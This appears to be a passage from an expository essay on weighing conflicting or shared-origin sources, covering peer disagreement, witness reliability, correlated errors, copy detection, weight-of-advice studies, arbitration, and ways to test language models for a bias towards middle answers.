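This is a weak defence of middle answers. An assistant that always said 0.5 would guard against strange arrangements of evidence but ignore every informative report. Assuming that the evidence is conditionally independent cuts the worst-case regret by about nine-tenths. Chen and colleagues show that the regret falls to zero if one expert knows everything the other knows and more, and the person combining the forecasts knows how each expert's forecasts are usually distributed. That person can identify the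 better-informed expert, whose forecasts are more spread out, and should adopt that expert's answer.

### Splitting the difference between peers

Philosophers use "splitting the difference" as a name for the equal weight view, which says that someone who finds that an epistemic peer disagrees should give the peer's opinion as much weight as their own. Epistemic peers, in the usual sense, are people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) rejects the view, which he takes to require averaging. On that reading, if an agnostic gives the existence of God a probability of 0.5 and an atheist gives it 0.1, both should move to 0.3.

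Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, uses a restaurant bill to argue for moving towards a peer's view. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each friend should then consider the two answers about equally likely. This splits their confidence between $43 and $45, but it gives no support to $44, which neither calculated.

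Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends equal weight with the example of two friends who judge a long series of horse races and expect to be equally accurate. If one friend were entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, she would end up almost certain that she was the better judge, without ever checking a result. Elga considers this absurd, since she can't learn from the disagreements alone who made the mistakes.

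The main objection to splitting the difference is that it can ignore the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2, and one peer says 0.2 while the other misreads it and says 0.8. Averaging moves both to 0.5, just as it would if the evidence had supported 0.8. On the total evidence view, which Kelly defends, a person's belief should depend on both the original evidence and the peer's disagreement. Here that presumably means a probability below 0.5.

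Defenders of equal weight, known as conciliationists, reply that the peer who judged correctly can't use that fact to break the tie, because the other peer feels just as sure of having read the evidence correctly. Elga argues that when two friends judge the same races, even one who has in fact judged far better gets no evidence of it by comparing verdicts. This is persuasive when neither person can check anything further, but less so for an assistant that has both the opinions and the studies behind them, because it can check the studies to see who misread them.

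Giving two people's opinions equal weight does not always mean being equally confident in their answers. If one friend says that everyone owes $28 for a modest dinner and the other says $280, the first can reasonably stay confident. Elga's version of the equal weight view allows this because it tells people to consider how likely they would have thought they were to be right, before doing the sum, if this kind of disagreement arose. Most people would expect that when a friend's answer seems absurd to them, the friend has usually made the mistake. Elga adds that the view "does not in general call for simply averaging" two people's probabilities.

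Another problem with averaging is that the result can depend on the order in which someone meets her peers. Easwaran and colleagues imagine someone who assigns a claim a probability of 0.3 and meets peers who assign it 0.5 and 0.8. If she averages with each in turn, she ends at 0.6 if she meets the peer at 0.5 first, and at 0.525 if she meets the other first. Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, proposes taking a new average over everyone met so far. At a minimum, this requires her to remember how many people have already influenced each belief.

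Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, looked for a precise rule that would keep the spirit of equal weight while respecting Bayesian updating. Exact averaging fails, but rules that only come close to the midpoint can succeed. In one of their examples, any such rule must miss the midpoint for some claim by more than 1/16. Such a rule also cannot always bring the peers into exact agreement while moving both by the same amount. McCutcheon, in *Difference-splitting and the Equal Weight View*, agrees that averaging risks incoherence over time but notes special cases where Bayesian updating comes close to averaging.

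Easwaran and colleagues argue that the essential idea of equal weight is anonymity, meaning that the result should stay the same if the two people swap opinions. Averaging satisfies this, but so does multiplying the odds. They quote a later case of Christensen's in which a doctor is 97% confident of a dosage, allowing for mistakes in the calculation, and an equally qualified colleague independently reaches the same dosage with 96% confidence. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, though it is hard to see why a second opinion that confirms the answer should make anyone less sure of it. Multiplying the odds, starting from an even prior, would raise it to 99.9%.

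How much agreement should raise confidence depends largely on where the uncertainty comes from. The doctors worry about arithmetic mistakes, and two people rarely make the same mistake, so their agreement removes most of the doubt even though they read the same chart. If both were 96% confident because the chart was ambiguous, a second reading would remove much less doubt. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), multiplying odds effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own when the opinions are about objective chances, such as a coin's bias. This is right only if the other person has evidence to add.

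### What a witness's report is worth

Witnesses usually assert something without giving a probability. Their reliability enters Bayes' rule through the likelihood ratio, which a single figure such as "80% reliable" may not determine. Suppose a witness calls a light red 90% of the time when it is red and 30% of the time when it is green. If she reports red, the odds of red rise by a factor of 0.9/0.3 = 3. If she reports green, the odds of green rise by a factor of 0.7/0.1 = 7, so her report of green is stronger evidence than her report of red.

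Easwaran and colleagues note that "reliability" can mean either the chance that a witness reports something when it is true or the chance that it is true when the witness reports it. These can differ greatly. Suppose 10% of a town's taxis are blue, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that a taxi was blue. Her report raises the odds that it was blue from 1/9 to 4/9, which is a probability of 31%. An assistant that treated her accuracy as the probability that her claim is true would answer 80%.

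Often nobody knows how reliable the witnesses are. Their agreement is then evidence about their reliability as well as about the claim, particularly if it would have been unlikely by chance. Suppose exactly one person in a line-up is guilty, and everyone in it is equally suspect at first. Two witnesses, who have not conferred, each had an even chance of seeing the culprit. A witness who saw the culprit names that person correctly, and one who saw nothing picks at random.

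| People in the line-up | Probability of guilt after one report | After two matching reports | Probability that a given witness saw the culprit, after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 60% |
| 10 | 55% | 93% | 85% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 99% | 98% |

Two witnesses guessing at random from a line-up of a hundred people would pick the same person only once in a hundred tries, so if two witnesses agree, they almost certainly saw something. In a line-up of two, guessers would agree half the time, so a match would be unremarkable. For the same reason, two vague reports that agree deserve less confidence than two specific ones that agree.

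Disagreement between two witnesses lowers confidence in both. If they name different people in a line-up of ten, the chance that each witness saw the culprit falls from 50% to 33%. Each named person has a 37% chance of being guilty, and there is a 27% chance that the culprit is someone else. An honest answer has to include both names and the possibility that neither is right.

These figures assume that guessers pick at random. Suppose instead that a newspaper has printed a photograph of one of the ten, and that a guesser picks that person 70% of the time. If two witnesses both name the person in the photograph, the probability of guilt is only 40%, not 93%, even though the witnesses never spoke to each other.

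## How much is a source worth when it shares an origin with others?

A second report adds less if its errors tend to match those of the first. For numerical estimates, the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose k sources are equally precise, each with standard error s, and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Each error then has a shared part, which accounts for a fraction ρ of its variance, and a private part, which accounts for the rest. Averaging the k reports divides the variance of the private part by k but leaves the shared part as it was. The variance of the average is

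s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The average of n independent sources would have a variance of s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the k dependent ones are worth:

n = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) implies that five sources whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

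| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 5 sources | 20 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The limit is 1/ρ, however many sources there are, and Clemen and Winkler call such bounds "remarkably low". The best estimate is still the plain average, because the sources are equally precise and equally correlated with one another, so the correlation affects only how confident to be in that estimate.

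### When the best estimate lies outside the range

If one source is more precise than the other, correlation also changes the estimate. With standard errors s₁ and s₂, the weight on the first report that minimises the variance is

w = (s₂² − ρs₁s₂) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

Suppose a precise source reports 10 with a standard error of 1, a rough source reports 13 with a standard error of 2, and ρ is 0.8. The precise source gets a weight of 2.4/1.8 = 1.33, which leaves −0.33 for the rough one:

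1.33 × 10 − 0.33 × 13 = 9.0

The best estimate is lower than both reports. Suppose a precise appraiser values a company at $10 million and a rougher one values it at $13 million. Both use the same sales forecast, but the rough appraiser relies on it more. On average, when the precise appraiser is $1 million too high, the rough one is $1.6 million too high, so an overly optimistic forecast raises both valuations and opens a gap between them. When the rough valuation is higher, the precise one is probably too high as well, on average by a third of the gap. The gap here is $3 million, so the best estimate is $1 million below the precise valuation, or $9 million.

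The less precise appraiser's figure gets a negative weight whenever ρ exceeds s₁/s₂, which is 0.5 here. The best estimate depends heavily on ρ. It is 10.6 if ρ is 0, 10.0 if ρ is 0.5, and 8.3 if ρ is 0.9. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* reports the same sensitivity for a more general model. The negative weight also brings only a small benefit. At ρ = 0.8, it reduces the standard error from 1 to 0.89, but if the errors were in fact independent, the same weights would raise it to 1.5. Someone who is only guessing at the correlation would do better to use the precise appraiser's figure.

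### Three outlets and one denial

Suppose three news outlets, all repeating one agency report, say that a minister has resigned. A fourth source, which made its own inquiries, denies it. Before these reports, the resignation was as likely as not. The agency and the fourth source are each right 80% of the time, so each independent report multiplies or divides the odds by 4.

- Counting reports gives odds of 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 16, a probability of 0.94 that the minister resigned.
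- Counting origins gives odds of 4 ÷ 4 = 1, a probability of 0.5.

The probability of 0.94 comes from double counting, or treating reports that share an origin as separate evidence. The correct answer is the midpoint, 0.5, so an assistant that gives it may have weighed the evidence carefully.

Accounting for shared origins can also move an answer away from the middle. If two outlets repeat the agency's claim and two sources deny it after separate inquiries, counting reports gives the claim a probability of 0.5. Counting origins leaves one against two and lowers the probability to 0.2. If three outlets repeat the claim, counting reports gives 0.8 but counting origins still gives 0.2, so most of the reports support a claim that is probably false.

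False stories do spread this way. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) cites a 2018 study that found that more than 80% of the climate-change-denying blogs it examined relied on one person, who had done no relevant research.

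### Copies, papers and shared methods

To count origins, a reader needs to know which original observation or study each report came from. How much an extra report adds depends on how it is related to the others.

A verbatim copy adds no evidence for the claim, since it would read the same whether the original was right or wrong. At most it shows that somebody thought the original worth copying. Rewritten copies are harder to recognise, and they sometimes contain something new. If a reporter rewords an agency story but also phones the minister's office, only what the office confirms is separate evidence.

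Several papers can come from one study. A trial's investigators might publish the main results, then an analysis of the older patients, then a five-year follow-up. If the trial happened to enroll unusually healthy patients, that skews the results in all three papers, and an analyst who pools them as three trials counts the same people more than once. The follow-up still adds new information about whether the benefit lasts.

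Studies that share a method are the easiest to mistake for independent ones, because their participants and authors may all differ. Suppose ten surveys ask people how many hours they exercise in a month. Each has a standard error of 3 hours from sampling, and their shared wording shifts all the answers by an unknown amount, typically about 2 hours. Averaging the surveys reduces the sampling error to 0.95 hours, which is the standard error that inverse-variance weighting would give. But averaging doesn't reduce the shift, so the true standard error is about 2.2 hours. Even a thousand more surveys with the same wording couldn't bring it below 2, so one study that used activity trackers might help more.

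### Why one report per origin can be too few

Keeping only one report from each origin is right for copies, but it discards evidence if every report carries some of its own. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much this loses in an artificial setting they built to test language models. Two sources each issue three reports on a yes/no question, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The reports from one source are noisy readings of the same hidden value, so their errors are correlated. Because the whole mechanism is known, Bayes' rule gives an exact posterior against which simpler rules can be compared. The last three columns show how far each rule typically falls from that posterior, as a root-mean-square distance in percentage points.

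| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports | Keep the first report | Keep the majority view | Count all as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 21 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 15 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Ignoring the dependence does less harm than keeping only the first report from each source when the correlation is 0.3, but more harm when it is 0.6. Keeping each source's majority view is better than keeping its first report unless the reports are identical, because the first of three may be the odd one out. In the top row, the reports share only a label, as when three people at one institute take separate measurements, so discarding two of the three only loses information.

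The formula for the equivalent number of sources gives 1.9 and 1.4 in the middle rows, slightly more than the exact values of 1.7 and 1.3. The formula assumes numerical estimates with bell-shaped errors, so it is only a rough guide for yes/no reports.

### When nobody knows how much the sources share

Robots that exchange position estimates often can't tell how much of their data came from the same place. If they treat the estimates as independent, the combined estimate is overconfident, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns. The remedy it recommends is covariance intersection, which gives each source a share of the weight, ω (omega) and 1 − ω, before adding up their precisions:

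1/s² = ω/s₁² + (1 − ω)/s₂²

The estimate weights each report by its term in this sum. If the sources state their own errors correctly, the stated error of the result is never too small, however their errors are correlated. For bell-shaped distributions, the method is the same as the logarithmic pool.

The user usually picks the ω that makes s smallest. For a single number, this always puts all the weight on the more precise source, so the two appraisers' figures would give 10 with a standard error of 1. The method is more useful when each source is good at something different. Suppose one station locates a ship to within 1 km east to west and 3 km north to south, and another station does the reverse. Weighting them equally gives a standard error of about 1.3 km in both directions. Assuming independence would give 0.95 km, which might overstate the precision.

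The drawback of this safety is that covariance intersection ignores any independent information the sources have. *State Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the method's treating all the data as totally correlated. The logarithmic pool would likewise stay at 0.8 for the two witnesses who both reported a red light, even though they are independent. Split covariance intersection, a variant that Shao and colleagues mention, separates errors known to be independent from errors whose correlation is unknown, so it can help only someone who knows which errors belong in each group.

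### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

Sometimes the reports themselves reveal that sources are dependent. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) reasoned that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two independent sources will often agree on the truth but rarely make the same mistake.

In one model of copying, a copier takes each value from another source with probability c and otherwise finds the value independently. Values found independently are wrong with probability ε, and the errors are spread evenly over n false values. With c = 0.8, ε = 0.2 and n = 100, two independent sources give the same false answer with probability ε²/n = 0.0004. If one copies the other, the probability is about 0.16. Each shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2 and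 a disagreement divides them by 5.

In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copy from a third, with some errors, and a majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Giving more weight to sources that usually agree with the majority makes the result worse, because the copied source and one of its copiers then look the most accurate. Identifying the copiers depends on identifying the false answers, and vice versa, so the algorithm alternates between the two until the results settle. A probable copier keeps part of its vote because it may have found some values itself.

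Dong and colleagues then used the listings of 877 online bookstores to try to work out who wrote 1,263 computer-science books. They checked the author names for 100 of the books against the covers.

| Method | Author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting stores by estimated accuracy, ignoring copying | 79% |
| Allowing for copying | 83% |
| Allowing for copying and for accuracy | 87% |
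| The same, also treating similar author lists as partial agreement | 89% |

The improvement is substantial, but the method relies on comparing sources across many questions. It flagged 508 of the 2,916 pairs of bookstores with at least ten books in common as probably dependent. Someone with four articles about one event has much less to go on, although the same misspelt name in three of them would be a strong hint of a shared origin. Copiers can also disguise themselves by making up more of their values. In a simulation with 25 honest sources, only five of them independent, it took about 500 colluding sources to get one false value accepted if they copied 80% of their other values from a ringleader, but only six if they copied half and made up the rest.

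### How people handle shared origins

People often count the same information twice even when they know exactly how the reports are related. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, call this correlation neglect. In their experiment, participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, made independent and equally good estimates. Participants saw A's estimate and the reports of three intermediaries, each of which averaged A's estimate with a different one of the other three.

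In an example from the instructions that Enke and Zimmermann gave participants, A's estimate is 810 and the other three are 126 (B), 1,078 and 937. The screen shows A's estimate unchanged and averages each of the others with it, so participants see 810, 468, 944 and 873.5. A participant could undo the averaging (B's estimate is twice 468 minus 810) and take the mean of the original estimates, about 738. Averaging the numbers on the screen instead gives about 774, with A's estimate receiving 62.5% of the weight.

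Enke and Zimmermann scored answers from 0, for using the four estimates correctly, to 1, for averaging the displayed numbers. The median score was 0.68 among 47 participants, compared with 0.05 among 47 others whose intermediaries just passed on B, C and D. Tripling the payments barely changed the result (0.65), and answers didn't improve over the ten rounds. But in a simpler version of the task, the median was 0.00. Participants also differed widely. A statistical model with two types of participant put 17% close to the correct method and 83% close to averaging the displayed numbers.

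Yousif and colleagues had 240 people read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one article on each side. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving. Compared with the third group, the average rating was 15 points higher in the group that read four experts and 13 points higher in the group that read one expert cited four times. The 2-point difference was not statistically significant, even though participants could generally pick out the experts they had read about.

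The readers may still have been rational, because four journalists who choose the same expert may know that she is good, and four economists who study the same published figures aren't fully independent either. To weaken the first explanation, Yousif and colleagues replaced the journalists with students who could not have checked the claims, and gave every essay the same facts. The result was much the same, with gains of 12 points for separate sources and 11 for a repeated one. In another version, half the participants said beforehand that separate sources would be more believable. Even for them, the difference between a 14-point gain for a repeated source and a 20-point gain for separate ones was not significant. But that comparison involved only about 80 people, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 6 points.

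Readers did much better when the claim was that a bear had been seen at a school. Four articles citing separate students raised confidence by 23 points, while four citing the same student raised it by only 4. Readers probably find it easier to notice that four articles rely on one eyewitness than that they rely on one expert's forecast. They may also have thought economists less independent of one another than eyewitnesses, which would justify some of the difference between the two topics.

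## How can a bias towards the middle be measured?

Psychologists measure the influence of a second opinion with a number called the weight of advice. In their standard experiment, a participant estimates a quantity such as the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the change in the participant's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) credits the formula to several early studies, including *Taking advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997). *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of someone who first says 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155, which gives a weight of 5/13, or 0.38.

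The same calculation works for a model that reads several documents. The source weight is

source weight = (answer − others) ÷ (source − others)

where "others" is the other source's figure, or the mean of the other figures if there are several. A weight of 0 means that the model ignored the source, and 1 means that it adopted the source's figure. With two sources, 0.5 is the midpoint. For the two drug trials that found benefits of 10 and 20 points, an answer of 12 gives the larger trial a weight of (12 − 20)/(10 − 20) = 0.8.

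The formula divides by zero when the sources agree, and it is unreliable when they nearly agree. If the sources give 10 and 12, rounding an answer from 11.5 to 12 changes the weight from 0.75 to 1. Answers outside the sources' range produce weights below 0 or above 1, which some researchers treat as exceptions, as in *Belief Revision and Delusions*. That would be a mistake in a test of models, since the right answer sometimes lies outside the range, as it did for the two appraisers who relied on the same sales forecast.

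In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) gave GPT-4 two predictions and measured its answer's distance from each, ignoring direction. This version of the formula hides answers that fall outside the range between the two predictions. If the predictions are 40 and 80 and the model answers 100, the usual formula gives the second prediction a weight of 1.5. Theirs gives 60/(60 + 20) = 0.75, the same as for an answer of 70.

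A weight reveals a bias only when compared with the weight that the source deserved. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, consider an adviser whose errors have a third of the variance of the participant's own. That adviser deserves a weight of 0.75, so someone who moves halfway has moved too little. An experimenter can vary the quality of the sources and fit a line through the results:

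observed weight − 0.5 = b × (deserved weight − 0.5)

A model that weighs its sources correctly has a b of 1, and one that always answers at the midpoint has a b of 0. If a model gives a weight of 0.7 to sources that deserve 0.9, b is 0.5, which is a split-the-difference bias. A b above 1 means the model favours the better source too strongly.

People give only modestly more weight to advice that seems better. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering about 17,000 people. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. People also take advice for reasons other than accuracy. Harvey and Fischer found that experienced participants took about twice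 as much advice on the most important judgments, apparently to share responsibility for mistakes.

### When an average weight hides choosing

Suppose one source gives a figure of 40 and another gives 80, and an experimenter asks a model the same question ten times. The mean source weight is 0.5 if the model answers 60 every time, and also if it answers 40 five times and 80 five times without ever averaging the two figures.

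Studies of advice-taking typically reported that people gave advice a mean weight of about 0.3, which suggested that they mix a little of it into their own estimate. But someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% also has a mean weight of 0.3. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, plotted the weights of individual answers and found three peaks, at 0, 0.5 and 1. According to Bednarik and Schultze, participants in their four experiments chose one of the two estimates nearly half the time and averaged them equally about 20% of the time.

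Later work found more compromise, but a lot of variation. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 answers from 49 studies. Weights strictly between 0 and 1 were the most common overall, but in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised. Love and colleagues had 89 people judge the proportions of blue and orange in a display, over enough trials to study each person separately. For most of them, a simple averaging model fit best.

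*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) reports an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining two estimates from other people. An assistant comparing two documents is likewise working with other people's estimates, so the low weight people place on advice in advice-taking studies is a poor benchmark for it.

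Himmelstein and Budescu separate choosing from averaging by modelling an answer in two stages. The first stage gives the probabilities that a person ignores the advice, adopts it or compromises, and the second gives the distribution of the weight placed on the advice when they compromise. When they applied this model to an earlier study in which people preferred advice from algorithms, they found that people adopted algorithmic advice outright more often but did not give it more weight when they compromised.

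The weights may also depend on how far apart the sources are. Love and colleagues plot how far each answer moved against how far it started from the advice. Averaging with a fixed weight gives one straight line, a mixture of ignoring the advice and adopting it gives two, and a curve means that the weight changes with distance. As the example of the possibly unsound sources showed, it can be reasonable to change the weight in this way, averaging two close figures but choosing between two distant ones.

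### When the sources are placed around the answer

A different problem comes from labour arbitration, where an arbitrator sets the pay rise when a union and an employer can't agree. Awards usually fall between the two final offers, so critics suspect that arbitrators simply split the difference. Farber (1981), in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*, argued that this evidence is misleading because the parties are likely to place their offers around the award they expect.

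Suppose the facts of a pay dispute support a rise of 6%, and both sides know it. The union asks for 8% and the employer offers 4%. In another town the facts support 9%, so the offers are 11% and 7%. An arbitrator who looks only at the facts awards 6% and 9%, which are also the midpoints of the offers. An arbitrator who splits the difference would make the same awards, so collecting more awards of this kind wouldn't show whether the offers had any influence.

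Researchers can measure a bias towards the middle by changing the two sides' offers without changing the facts. Bloom (1986), in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, prepared case files from four real disputes over police pay in New Jersey. Each arbitrator received one file, and arbitrators with the same file saw different pairs of offers. In all four disputes, the average award rose when the midpoint of the offers rose. Bloom concluded that arbitrators as a group tend to split the difference, though the awards varied so much that individual arbitrators may have studied the facts closely and disagreed about them. Arbitrators returned awards for only about one in nine of the 527 exercises he mailed.

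An earlier experiment by Bazerman and Farber shows how an artificial test can go wrong. They made up 25 disputes in which the offers had no connection to the facts. Of the 1,522 awards, 25% matched one of the offers exactly and another 13% fell outside the range between them, which seldom happens in real arbitration. Bloom thought the cases had confused the arbitrators when the facts supported an award far from both offers, so he kept his own offers within a range that the arguments in the file could support.

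A fair test for a bias towards the middle has to vary where the correct answer lies, including outside the sources' range. If an experimenter creates two conflicting documents by raising a true figure in one and lowering it by the same amount in the other, the truth is always in the middle, and a model that always averages gets a perfect score. Altering the figure in only one document always puts the truth at one end, so averaging is always wrong.

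### A test with four cases

Such a test is easy to build with probabilities. Suppose a claim starts out equally likely to be true or false, and each report on it is right 75% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3, and a "no" divides them by 3. The last case uses one source that is right 95% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time, so their reports multiply or divide the odds by 19 and 1.5 respectively.

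| Reports | Correct | Averaging | Counting every report as independent | Choosing one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes and one no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 or 0.25 |
| Two independent yeses | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Three yeses from one origin and one no | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.75 or 0.25 |
| A yes from the 95% source and a no from the 60% source | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The averaging column is the mean (linear pool) of the probabilities that each report would justify alone. For the three yeses and one no, it is (3 × 0.75 + 0.25)/4 = 0.63.

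One yes against one no is a weak test of splitting the difference, because a careful model, an averaging model and a model that counts every report all answer 0.50. The two independent yeses separate averaging from the correct method, because an averaging model can't go above 0.75. The three yeses from one origin expose double counting. The correct answer in that case is 0.50, and the averaging model misses it too, so averaging can move answers away from the middle as well as towards it.

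A model's answers across all four cases can show which part of the task it gets wrong. A model that answers 0.50, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.68 accounts for the shared origin but averages across origins. One that always answers 0.50 is right in two of the four cases, so a single accuracy score would overstate its ability.

A model that chooses one report is harder to identify. If it picks at random, its average answer is the same as the averaging model's in every row, so the experimenter again has to look at individual answers. If it always picks the more reliable source, its answer in the last row is nearly correct, which makes it hard to distinguish from a model that weighs both reports properly. Replacing the 60% source with one that is right 90% of the time separates them. The correct answer is then 0.68, while averaging gives 0.53 and choosing the better source gives 0.95.

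Because these cases state the reliabilities, they partly test arithmetic. A model might understand the evidence and still fail to multiply the odds. The experimenter can check for this by describing the same situations in ordinary prose, for instance with three articles that quote one agency, and comparing the answers. Prose makes the test more realistic but the correct probability less certain, which is why Shao and colleagues used an artificial setting with an exact posterior.

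### Scoring hedged answers

Most answers to real questions are in words, and there are too many to grade by hand, so researchers often use a second language model as a judge. They give it the answer and a description of what to look for, and it returns a score. In one set of tests in *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, the judge rated answers to political questions from 1 (most direct) to 5 (most hedged).

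A coarse scale can miss real differences. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, had a judge score false balance from 0 to 3 in answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution. The scores hardly changed when the user sounded more sceptical, because nearly all of them were already at the bottom of the scale. Two other measures detected a change. In answers about climate change from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of phrases asserting the scientific consensus nearly tripled. In comparisons of paired answers to the same question, a judge rated the answer to the strongly sceptical user more assertive than the answer to the neutral user in 64% of pairs.

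Comparing pairs of answers avoids the problem of a scale with too few steps, but it shows only which answer is firmer, not which is right. Counting phrases takes little work and detects small differences, but it treats "the drug may cause drowsiness" as a hedge even if that is exactly what the trials found. Combined scores can also mislead. Cheon's score added hedging and false-balance phrases and subtracted assertive ones. In Llama's climate answers, the score fell because assertive phrases increased, while hedging stayed about the same. Reporting each count separately is safer.

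Judges are also sensitive to how the experimenter asks. *Jagged Judges* tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repeating a question or making trivial changes to it altered only 2–9% of verdicts on average. But when the researchers falsely told the judges that three independent reviewers disagreed, the judges reversed 54% of their yes/no verdicts on hedging. On the five-point scale, 32% of verdicts moved by two or more points. Across the study's tasks, switching between yes/no questions and the five-point scale also reversed the direction in which verdicts tended to move. The best easily obtained warning of an unstable verdict was disagreement among several judges, so an experimenter could use several judges and have people review the cases on which they disagree.

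Even a reliable hedging score doesn't show whether the hedge was justified. Liu and colleagues break an answer into separate claims and check each claim against each document. One of their scores is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. In their example, four of six claims are in conflict, which gives 0.67. The other score is the proportion of relevant documents that contradict each claim, averaged over the claims. Lower is better on both. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it.

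This works well for finding answers that ignore a conflict, but not answers that hedge too much. Suppose one document reports a large, careful trial in which a drug worked, and another reports a small, badly flawed trial in which it didn't. The claims "the drug works" and "the drug does not work" each score 0.5 on the second measure. "Some trials found a benefit and others did not" gets a perfect 0, because each document supports part of it. The method counts documents without weighing the quality of their evidence, so it would reward false balance here.

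A better score compares how firm the answer is with how firm it should be. The experimenter prepares sets of documents about a claim, with evidence ranging from evenly balanced to one-sided, and assigns each set the probability that its evidence justifies. Readers, or a panel of judges, then see only the model's answer and estimate how probable it makes the claim sound. They might take "Some evidence suggests that the drug works" to mean a probability of 0.6, which is about right if the evidence supports 0.6 but far too weak if it supports 0.95. If the model hedges by habit, the readers' estimates will be similar for every set instead of rising with the evidence.

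The readers should also say which side the answer presents as better supported, which separates false balance from hedging.

Asking the model how it weighed its sources is a poor substitute for these methods. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate its trust in each predictor. When both predictors had made large errors, GPT-4 gave slightly less weight to predictions labelled as human than to unlabelled ones, but its trust ratings did not differ significantly.

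### Order, repetition and prior beliefs

Models sometimes favour a source because of its position in the input. Suppose a model gives 70% of the weight to whichever source comes first. With sources of 40 and 80, it answers 52 when the 40 comes first and 68 when the 80 does. An experimenter who only put the 40 first would think that the model favoured the lower figure, and one who averaged both orders would get 60 and think that it split the difference. Feng and colleagues ran every pairing of predictors in both orders. Reporting the two orders separately shows how much of the weight depends on position.

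A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. Repeating the question shows whether the model averages the sources or alternates between them. Many experiments instead minimize the randomness, which makes results easier to reproduce but can hide a mixture of answers. A model that would otherwise answer 40 in 55% of runs and 80 in the rest may then answer 40 every time and seem certain. Experiments also need more than one question, because a hundred answers about one drug may reflect something peculiar to that drug. Rewording the questions helps too, and Cheon wrote each one in five ways.

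Memories from training can also make averaging look like choosing one source. Suppose two documents give a benefit of 10 and 20 points, and the model remembers a third trial that found 30. If it weights all three equally, it answers 20, and the source weight is the same as if it had adopted the second document's figure and ignored the first. Using an invented drug may not fully prevent this, because the model may have expectations about what drugs usually do.

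The four-case test has a similar weakness, because a model may not start by treating the claim as equally likely to be true or false. If it starts at 0.70, the correct response to one yes and one no is also 0.70. Reversing the question helps to explain such an answer. A model that gives 0.70 to "the shipment arrived" and 0.30 to "the shipment did not arrive" is applying a prior expectation about shipments, while one that gives 0.70 to both tends to agree with whichever claim it is given.

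### Forced and free answers

The answer format can create or hide a compromise. A yes/no question rules out hedging, and a request for a single number rules out a range. If a model answers "between 10 and 20 points" in free text, recording the answer as 15 would credit the model with an average it never gave.

Arbitration takes two forms. In conventional arbitration the arbitrator may set any figure, while in final-offer arbitration the arbitrator must pick one of the two offers. A forced choice shows which offer the arbitrator finds more reasonable, but not how much more reasonable or whether a figure in between would have been better. Bloom describes an earlier attempt by him and Orley Ashenfelter to use both forms in New Jersey. They inferred what arbitrators thought fair from their forced choices, then checked whether the freely set awards followed the same standard. The simpler versions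 of their analysis could not rule out that arbitrators mechanically split the difference between the offers, but the more detailed versions rejected it.

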